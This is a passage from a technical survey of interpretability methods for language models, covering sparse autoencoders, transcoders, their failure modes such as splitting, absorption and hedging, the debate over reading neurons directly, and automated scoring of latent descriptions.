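Sharkey then supervised work by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), who moved to the residual stream of two public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They collected 5 to 50 million activations on text from the Pile, a large public dataset, and could train an autoencoder in under an hour on one graphics card. Their encoder was the transpose of the decoder, so each latent used the same direction to detect a feature and to rebuild it.

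Cunningham and colleagues judged the latents mainly by an automatic score, in which one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict the latent's activity. Sparse latents scored well above single coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal and independent component analysis. But this lead shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the sparse latents had almost no advantage.

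Dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation had coordinates scored about as well as overcomplete ones. Extra latents improved the reconstruction but did not make a typical latent easier to describe. Reconstruction error also changed smoothly with sparsity, with no bend to suggest a natural number of active latents. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition.

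Their method worked less well on MLP neurons, because so many latents died that sometimes fewer survived than there were neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, focused on these neurons but used a very simple model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. Because the model has no later layers, a latent in the MLP affects its predictions directly.

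Bricken and colleagues had first tried to avoid the problem by training models whose neurons were rarely active, which removes superposition. The neurons still mixed unrelated features, because mixing can lower the loss when a model is trained to predict text. Suppose four equally common situations are each followed by a different token, and a model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two situations, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69.

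"Towards Monosemanticity" decomposed the activations of an ordinary transformer after training, using 8 billion activation vectors. The researchers thought the latents looked sharper with more data. Many latents respond to a particular token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical writing. One dictionary had over 100 latents that respond mainly to "the".

To check whether the latents depended on the training run, they trained a second transformer from a different random start, with its own dictionary of 4,096 latents. They matched each latent in the first dictionary with the one in the second whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. A small part of this gap may come from each latent having 4,096 possible matches, while each neuron had 512. Latents that respond to the same text can also differ in their measured effects.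 The two for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91 in their activity but only 0.23 in their effects on the model's predictions across the vocabulary, largely because of small, noisy effects on unrelated tokens.

The table compares the set-ups of the three studies.

| Model | Site | Coordinates | Latents | Training vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer model | MLP neurons | 1,024 | Up to 102,400 | About 15 million |
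| Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Mainly residual stream | 512 and 1,024 | 0.5 to 8 times the coordinates | 5 to 50 million |
| One-layer model | MLP neurons | 512 | 512 to 131,072 | 8 billion |

### What each site contains

The residual stream at a given layer contains everything the earlier layers have added and not removed. A latent there may represent something the network computed many layers earlier, as the slowly fading importance curves for BERT suggest. Residual stream latents are therefore useful for studying what the model represents about a token, but they are poor evidence of which component computed it.

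An MLP's output contains only what that MLP adds to the residual stream at one token. An attention layer's output contains what the layer brings in from other tokens. In "the river bank", for example, a latent for rivers might be active in the attention output at "bank", and a latent for the edge of a river might be active in the MLP output that follows. The residual stream could then contain both, along with the identity of the word "bank" from the first layer.

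In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders at all three sites. For attention, they joined the heads' outputs into one vector before the final linear step and learned one dictionary for the whole layer, so a latent can combine information from several heads. They also found many near-duplicate latents across the dictionaries for different layers, as expected if the same features persist through the network. The total number of latents therefore greatly overstates the number of distinct features.

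### Transcoders

Suppose a latent before an MLP represents Polish surnames, and editing it changes a latent after the MLP. This shows that the two are connected on that input, but not whether Polish surnames always have this effect or whether English surnames would have it too. The influence passes through hundreds or thousands of neurons, and how strongly each responds depends on the rest of the input.

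Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem by replacing the MLP itself. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the MLP's input x and tries to produce the MLP's output:

a = ReLU(Wx + c), ŷ = Da + b,

with training to minimise ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

An autoencoder on the MLP's output can list the features that the MLP produced. A transcoder also shows which directions in the input activate each of them. If latent i in one layer has the atom dᵢ, and latent j in a later layer has the encoder row wⱼ, then latent i directly adds

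aᵢ(dᵢ · wⱼ)

to the pre-activation of latent j at the same token. Only aᵢ depends on the input. For dᵢ = (0.8, 0.6) and wⱼ = (1, 0.5), the product dᵢ · wⱼ is 1.1. If aᵢ is 2, latent i contributes 2.2, and if aᵢ is 3 it contributes 3.3. The connection strength of 1.1 is the same for every text, so researchers can read it from the weights alone.

The same calculation works for the model's input vocabulary. Multiplying each token's starting vector by a latent's encoder row shows how much that token directly activates the latent. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

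Dunefsky and colleagues also compared the readability of transcoder and autoencoder latents. They took 50 random latents of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, shuffled them, and read the texts that activated each latent most strongly without knowing which kind it was. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder latents and 38 autoencoder latents, and no pattern for one transcoder latent and four autoencoder latents. With 50 of each, this difference is too small to favour either method. Among the latents with a clear pattern, 16 from the autoencoder and six from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

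A transcoder can match an MLP's output while computing it differently. The connections between the transcoder's latents describe the transcoder exactly, but how well they describe the original MLP depends on how closely the two outputs agree across many inputs.

Some of what an MLP does is close to linear, and an ordinary transcoder has to use latents to represent it. The skip transcoders of McDougall and colleagues add a direct linear path, so the output becomes Da + b + Sx, where S is a learned matrix. This lowered the error at a given L0. But the linear path has no latents, so the computation it handles still lacks a readable description.

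### Larger models and open collections

In 2024 researchers applied autoencoders to commercial chatbots. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May, decomposed the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions kept at least 65% of the variance. In June, Gao and colleagues described a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. The largest dictionary for each chatbot has more than 100 times as many latents as the largest one for the one-layer model, but covers only one place in the chatbot's network.

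Outside researchers can't collect activations from either model, so much later work has relied on open models. Lieberum and colleagues' Gemma Scope, also from 2024, covers every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. *Making LLMs Explainable*, a newsletter article about the release, points out that earlier work had looked at individual layers.

Gemma Scope 2 extends this coverage to five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It was released in December 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), an online demonstration of the latents. For each model, the release contains the following dictionaries, with sizes rounded.

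| Type | Layers | Latents | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders at three sites | All | 16,000 or 256,000 | 10 or 100 |
| Autoencoders at three sites | Four | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| Transcoders | All | 16,000 or 256,000 | 10 or 100 |
| Crosscoders | Four together | 64,000 to 1 million | 50 or 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, two smallest models only | All together | 256,000 or 512,000 | 50 or 150 |

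Only the residual stream has autoencoders with a million latents. A crosscoder uses one code to reconstruct activations from several layers. Yun and colleagues had shared a dictionary between layers but computed a separate code for each layer, so a feature that lasted for six layers appeared in six codes. A crosscoder can represent such a feature with one latent. In Gemma Scope 2, each crosscoder latent reads from a single layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones, so it can't use information from later layers to explain activations in earlier ones. Cross-layer transcoders apply the same idea to the inputs and outputs of MLPs.

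Every dictionary also has a version for the chat model of the same size. To make these, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from public datasets, had the chat models answer them, and continued training the existing dictionaries on the resulting activations.

In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team writes that it has given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, so the new collection is not a sign of growing confidence in the method. In the technical paper, the team expresses more interest in using the dictionaries to debug strange behaviour than in designing new kinds of autoencoder.

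### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, but a model may be sensitive to some directions and ignore others. The usual fidelity test therefore measures the effect on the model's predictions:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text and record its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.
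2. Run it again on the same text, replacing the activation at the chosen site with its reconstruction at every token.
3. Subtract the original loss from the new one.

Cunningham and colleagues report the result as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. When they replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40, equivalent to a rise in loss from 3.22 to 3.69. The geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from 4% to 2.5%, so the reconstruction had lost a good deal of the information the model uses to predict tokens.

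Many papers turn the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered,

(L₀ − L_rec) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the original loss, L_rec is the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is the loss when the activation is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0%.

The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on how much the loss rises when the activation is set to zero. If zeroing the activation in the Pythia example raised the loss to 8, the reconstruction would recover 90% of the loss. At a less important site, where zeroing raised the loss only to 3.9, a reconstruction that caused the same 0.47 rise would recover only 31%. Zeroing the residual stream removes almost all of the model's information about the text, so even a poor reconstruction can get a high percentage there.

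Gao and colleagues used a more demanding comparison. They found that GPT-4 with reconstructed activations predicts text as well as a model trained with about 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

McDougall and colleagues report the raw rise in loss, measured on about 2 million tokens. The rise was consistently larger for the residual stream than for MLP or attention outputs, although the unexplained share of variance was similar at all three sites. A likely reason is that replacing an MLP's output changes only one term of the running sum, while replacing the residual stream changes the whole sum. If the residual stream has a variance of 100 and the MLP output has a variance of 4, leaving 10% unexplained means an average squared error of 10 for the residual stream and 0.4 for the MLP output. Comparing dictionaries from different sites by their rise in loss can therefore be misleading.

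Cunningham and colleagues had suggested training autoencoders to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. McDougall and colleagues combined the two aims for a few of their dictionaries. In a short final stage of training, they added a penalty on the difference between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction, scaled to stay in proportion to the squared error. This should favour latents that affect the model's predictions, but it also makes the fidelity test less independent, because the dictionary has been trained on nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

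A good score on the test shows that the code preserves the information the model needs to predict ordinary text. But the score is an average over tokens, so losing a rare but important feature might hardly change it.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The remainder, x − x̂, probably comes partly from features that have no atom in the dictionary, since larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones lack. It probably also comes from features that do have an atom but that the encoder failed to detect or gave too small a weight.

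The rest is harder to identify. A weak encoder is probably not the main cause, because better codes helped little in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. The remainder may include features that do not lie along single directions, such as the circles for days and months. McDougall and colleagues list as open problems whether such non-linear features exist, how much autoencoders miss, and how much this matters in practice.

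The remainder also complicates experiments that edit a latent. If a researcher changes the code from a to a′ and gives the model Da′ + b, the output changes both because of the edit and because the remainder is gone. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the remainder back, which gives the model

x + D(a′ − a).

Cunningham and colleagues edited the latents but kept the part of each activation that the dictionary missed, so any change in the model's output comes from the edit. But if the model's behaviour depends on something in the missed part, no edit to the latents can reveal it.

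## Whether the learned latents are the right units

A dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately and still divide them into parts that the language model does not use. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the ideal as a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts must leave some concepts out or combine several in one latent, and one with more must contain unused or duplicate latents. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and it depends on how finely one divides concepts.

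### Splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrow latents often replace a broad one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for mathematics that splits into latents for algebra, geometry and so on.

Suppose that texts about algebra have the activation (1, 0.3) and texts about geometry have (1, −0.3). With one atom at (1, 0), both activate the same latent, and the squared error for each text is 0.09. With two atoms, one for each kind of text, the error is zero and each text still activates only one latent. The latent's weight rises from 1 to 1.04, which adds less than 0.02 to the penalty at λ = 0.4. The latent for mathematics in general disappears, even though both kinds of text still have the same first coordinate.

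Each of the new latents is readable and accurate, but switching off the one for algebra does not remove mathematics from the activation. We also can't estimate the number of features by counting latents, since one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries has over 100 latents for "the".

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A latent may be active on almost every word that starts with S but inactive on "short", because "short" has its own latent that also encodes the first letter.

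Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. "Sand", which has no latent of its own, has the activation s, and "short" has the activation s + w. Two dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly.

| Atoms | Weights for "sand" | Weights for "short" | L0 for "short" | L1 for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and w | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
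| s and (s + w)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Either penalty is lower with the second dictionary. Under TopK, it leaves room in the code for another active latent. A one-layer encoder can also compute its codes easily. If the encoder row for the S latent is s − w, the pre-activation is 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short".

The saving depends on "short" always starting with S. If w also occurred without s, the merged atom would reconstruct those cases badly. Absorption is therefore a risk wherever one property implies another, as being a Labrador implies being a dog.

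The S latent's errors are among the words on which it is inactive, so they don't appear in a list of its top words, all of which start with S. To find these errors, Chanin and colleagues used spelling, because the correct answer is known for every word. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify a word's first letter from the activation. They then looked for words on which the probe identified the letter, the letter's own latents were inactive, and another active latent had an atom pointing partly in the probe's direction. They tested hundreds of autoencoders and concluded that changing the dictionary size or the sparsity was not enough to solve the problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive latent is not evidence that the information is absent.

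### Hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that a dictionary mixes correlated features together when it is too small, and that the reconstruction error causes this, not the sparsity penalty.

Suppose a dictionary has an atom for football, in the direction (1, 0), but no room for one for match scores, in the direction (0, 1). Scores appear in 60% of football texts and 10% of other texts. If the football latent is 1 for football texts and 0 for the rest, the best guess for the second coordinate is 0.6 when the latent is active and 0.1 when it is not. Training can produce both guesses with a bias of 0.1 and an atom of (1, 0.5), before scaling to length 1. The 0.5 is the difference between the two rates,

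P(scores | football) − P(scores | no football).

It would be zero if the two features were independent, but related topics in real text rarely are. The top texts for this latent could all be about football, giving a reader no reason to doubt the label, even though raising the latent would also push the model towards match scores.

Hedging gets worse as the dictionary gets narrower. A wider dictionary reduces hedging but allows more splitting and absorption, so there may be no size that avoids all three. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, but their innermost dictionaries are small and therefore prone to hedging.

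Zhang and Wang found that the latents that contribute most to the code tend to be less interpretable and more redundant than the others, a pattern that disappears when a score weights every latent equally. They measure this contribution as dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on an input, |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ|. In the hundreds of autoencoders they evaluated, with 4,000 to 128,000 latents each, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation, and over 30% in some. For GPT-2 small, sparser codes had higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and design. Stricter sparsity may therefore partly concentrate the code in a few broad latents instead of dividing it more finely.

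### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary keeps the latents of a smaller one and adds those that were missing. This would be expected if the latents were canonical, meaning that they formed a unique and complete list of units that cannot be divided further.

To test whether a small dictionary was complete, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger one into it. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 in some direction. If the small dictionary lacks that direction, adding a latent for it lowers the squared error from 1 to 0. If the small dictionary already supplies it, the reconstruction now contains the component twice, and the error rises from 0 to 1. In the experiment, some latents lowered the error and others raised it, so the small dictionary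 was incomplete, and the large one also contained alternative versions of what the small one already had.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents could be divided further by training a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary atoms of the first. A latent for Einstein decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The incompleteness result is the stronger of the two, because the second autoencoder is trained on the same objective as the first, which favors splitting any set of similar atoms into shared parts. The atom for Einstein should resemble those for other scientists, so splitting it does not show whether the language model uses "Einstein" as a unit or uses only the parts. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, which is sensible, but it means giving up on using the dictionary to determine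 how many features there are.

### Runs with different random seeds

Dictionaries of the same size also learn different latents when only the random seed, which sets their starting weights, changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. TopK dictionaries depended on the seed more than ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty did, even at the same sparsity.

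Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, matched latents the same way. An algorithm pairs the atoms of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their total cosine similarity, and a latent counts as shared if the cosine with its partner is at least 0.7. This is not a strict test, since at 0.7 one atom accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. Cho and colleagues suspected that the instability came from training on text unlike anything the language model had learned, so they also trained dictionaries on text each model had generated. These are the shares of latents found in both runs.

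| Language model | The Pile | FineWeb | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma 2B | 39% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 9% | 9% |

The model's own text did no better than ordinary web text. It did do better than collections of instructions and answers, at least for Pythia 2.8B, where the proportion of shared latents was 29% with the model's own text and 13% with the least stable instruction set. The choice of text matters somewhat, but it can't explain why so few latents match in the larger models. Too little training may explain part of that, because Cho and colleagues used only 100 to 150 million tokens per dictionary.

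Song and colleagues (2026), who argue that researchers should prioritize consistency, report a more encouraging average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in TopK dictionaries with suitable design choices. This figure is not directly comparable with the percentages above, because an average can be high even when many latents have no good match.

Runs would disagree somewhat even if every latent were real. If two runs each drew 131,000 features at random from a common pool, an overlap of 30% would imply a pool of about 437,000, so each dictionary would be an incomplete sample. Alternatively, the runs may divide the same activations in different, equally good ways, as the Einstein example suggests. Both probably happen, and the overlap alone can't distinguish them.

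The word atoms of Arora, Li and colleagues were more stable, with about two-thirds of the atoms in one run having a near-duplicate in the others. The idea of a pool helps explain this, because each run learned about 2,000 atoms and dictionaries larger than a few thousand mostly produced repeats, so each run came close to finding the whole pool. Transformer dictionaries keep finding new latents as they grow. The word data were also simpler, with one vector per word, and k-SVD had no encoder to learn. The matching rules differed too, since near-duplicates did not have to be paired one to one. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, and two-thirds is not far above the 54% for GPT-2 small.

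Arora, Li and colleagues dropped the unstable atoms, but doing the same for Llama 3 8B would discard most of the latents. Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee that a latent is meaningful, since two runs can produce the same error. For example, the sparsity penalty encourages absorption regardless of the seed.

### Features that need more than one direction

All these comparisons assume that a feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features that need several directions. They call a feature of this kind irreducible if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. They found irreducible features by grouping similar atoms from sparse autoencoders and examining the space each group spans. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and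 the months each lie in order on a circle.

If day k lies at an angle of 360k/7 degrees, its position is

(cos(360k/7), sin(360k/7)).

With room for seven atoms, the sparsest code for the days of the week gives each day its own latent. Each latent is readable, but the list of latents does not show that Monday comes after Sunday. The atoms lie on a circle, and the angles between them encode the order of the days, with a cosine of 0.62 for neighbouring days and −0.90 for days three apart. Adding two days is a rotation of 103 degrees from any starting day, whereas a description in terms of latents needs a separate rule for each starting day.

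Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. By editing the models' activations, they showed that the models use these circles to compute their answers.

Features with several dimensions are a smaller threat to sparse coding than they may seem. A 2024 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that most interpretability work could adapt to them, provided that features still combine by addition. Researchers would read a group of atoms together instead of one at a time. The note concludes that the field would have to start again if features did not combine by addition.

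Several methods from 2026 build such structure into the dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe subspace methods, which use a group of directions as a unit, and manifold methods, which allow for curved shapes such as the circle. Other methods use the order of the tokens, because a topic usually lasts for many tokens and a part of speech for one. The training loss of an ordinary autoencoder ignores this order. It is a sum over tokens, so shuffling them after the language model has processed them would not change it. Bhalla and colleagues add a term to the loss that pushes some latents towards similar values on neighbouring tokens. Lubana and colleagues first divide each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new. Each of these methods replaces one assumption about the shape of a feature with another, and its results depend on whether the new assumption suits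 the property under study.

### The case for reading neurons

Splitting, absorption and seed dependence all come from training a second model to explain the first. Bricken and colleagues justified this step by arguing that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

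Nick Cammarata, who helped establish that view, rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that most neurons in modern language models are readable as they are. He now thinks the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

The language model results count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In many current models, a neuron computes

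h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds h times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor works as a gate, and the second can have either sign. With a gate input of 2, for example, u · x = 3 gives h = 5.3 and u · x = −3 gives h = −5.3. The neuron then adds w in one case and subtracts it in the other, and the two can mean different things. Cammarata calls each sign a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

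This contrasts sharply with 2023, when Bricken and colleagues' rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. But the models, the tools and the standard have all changed since then. Whether a neuron seems interpretable also depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". The history connects these responses, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs. Cammarata regards such growth as the main source of apparently unrelated responses, and also says that the percentage of neurons found interpretable depends on how far into the weak activations one looks. Using neurons as the units avoids the choice of dictionary size and seed, but one must still decide how finely to divide concepts.

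*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), gives more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier neurons had driven them and how later neurons used the output. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they also report that some neurons have unrelated roles.

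In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on another about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

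A neuron with one clear output can still respond to many different inputs, and a researcher who wants to know why it was active has to explain those inputs.

### Replies to the case for neurons

*Media Monitor* reports several sceptical responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. If a model often uses a combination as a unit, naming each neuron correctly would still not explain what the combination does.

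The number of neurons is a more practical difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token so that loss rises by no more than the same 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
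| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The share is 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model and 37.9% in the smallest. For each token, the largest model needs about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, while the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders use 10 to 150 latents at a site. These two figures come from tests with unequal loss, so the true gap may be smaller, but a complete description in neurons would be very long even if each neuron were readable.

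Explaining one behaviour takes far fewer units. In the 2026 study by Arora, Wu and colleagues, about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. The two results are compatible because a single grammatical choice uses only a little of what the model computes about a token.

The 90% estimate still needs an independent test. inneratom-ai plans one, in which people or models would relabel the neurons. All the evidence so far comes from models with public weights, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs.

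Neurons also exist only inside the MLPs. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the residual stream to hold more features than it has dimensions, even if the MLPs don't hold more features than they have neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more. If a stream with 5,000 coordinates receives the output of 40 layers with 20,000 neurons each, there are 160 neurons for every coordinate, so their output directions have to overlap. Readable neurons would help explain what each MLP adds to the stream, but a researcher who starts from the stream, or from a sentence embedding, would still have to separate the overlapping directions.

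## Scoring written explanations of latents

The largest dictionary for GPT-4 has 16 million latents, far too many for people to label, so language models now do most of the labeling. One model is given texts that activate a latent and writes a short description of what the latent represents. Another model is given only the description and predicts where the latent will be active in other texts. The better the predictions, the higher the description's score.

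### Simulating activations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this method for the neurons of GPT-2. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads texts that activate a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and writes a description.
2. GPT-4 simulates the neuron, using only the description to predict how active it is on each token of a text.
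3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Suppose a latent for returning has the activations 0, 0, 8, 2, 0 and 0 on the six words "we will return to the shop". If the simulator predicts 10 for "return" and 0 for the rest, the correlation is 0.97. If it puts the 10 on "shop" instead, the correlation is −0.25.

GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 of the descriptions (about one in 300) scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

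Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict an activation for every token. Researchers therefore used only a few texts per neuron or latent, and many of these were texts that activated it strongly.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the numerical prediction with a yes-or-no question. A latent is zero on almost all text, so most of what there is to predict is whether it is active at all. Their procedure has four steps:

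1. Run the language model and its autoencoder on 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent is active.
2. Show an explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked. The explainer writes a description.
3. Choose 100 passages that activate the latent, ten from each tenth of its range of activations, and 100 passages that don't.
4. Give a scorer model the description and five shuffled passages at a time, and ask which ones activate the latent.

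This is the detection test. One example in the scorer's instructions concerns a latent described as words for American football positions, specifically the tight end. The table gives the correct answers for the example's five passages, along with invented predictions.

| Passage | Latent active | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A tight end for the Patriots | Yes | Yes |
| Names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | No | No |
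| A defensive end for Louisiana State University | No | Yes |
| Videos about recent tragedies | No | No |
| A tackle and a guard | Yes | Yes |

Four of the five predictions are right, so the accuracy is 80%. The scorer finds both active passages (a recall of 100%), but only two of the three it picks are active (a precision of 67%). The description caused the mistake, because a defensive end is also a football position. In the full test, which has equal numbers of active and inactive passages, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

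Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In the football example, marks on "tight end" are correct, while marks on "defensive" and "to the" are not.

A description can do well on one test and badly on the other. One latent's description was about verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing. The scorer recognised such verbs when they were marked, but so many passages contain one that the description didn't help it pick out the passages that activate the latent.

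Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. EleutherAI, the research group that built the system, put the cost of describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and agree with people about as well. People rated 81 descriptions by how well each fitted passages that its latent was active on. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was much lower for two other tests, one that compares embeddings of the description and the passages (0.32) and one that measures whether the description makes the passages easier for a language model to predict (0.34).

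For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, while random descriptions scored 0.51 on both. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports almost the same medians for its own dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues also found that latents scored well above neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token.

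A description can have a detection accuracy of about 75% and still leave out half of what activates the latent. Suppose a latent is active equally often on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, but its description mentions only Socrates. The scorer finds half of the active passages and correctly rejects all the inactive ones, so its accuracy is 75% if the test has equal numbers of each.

### How the choice of passages affects the score

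The explainer's description depends on which passages it reads. For one latent, the explainer read the passages with the strongest activations and described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. This description scored 0.74 on detection. When the explainer read passages from the latent's whole activation range, it added related words such as "buff" and "Buffy", and the score rose to 0.93.

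For another latent, the wider sample led to a worse description. Given only the strongest activations, the explainer described the latent as being about food, especially leftovers, which scored 0.89. Given the wider sample, it produced a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average, however, sampling from the whole range gave better descriptions than using only the strongest activations. If the scorer's passages also come only from the top of the range, the test can't detect descriptions that are too narrow.

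The food latent also shows that these scores mix the quality of the latent with the quality of its explanation, since the same latent looked readable under one description and almost meaningless under another. Larger explainers and scorers also give higher scores. A fair comparison of two dictionaries therefore needs the same explainer, scorer and sampling method for both. Even then, high scores do not prove that training succeeded, since Korznikov and colleagues report 0.87 for autoencoders with parts frozen at random values and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

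The choice of inactive passages also matters. Most randomly chosen passages have nothing to do with the latent, so even a very broad description can exclude them. Because random passages rarely contain the words that activate the latent, they also can't show whether a latent responds to "bank" everywhere or only in texts about money.

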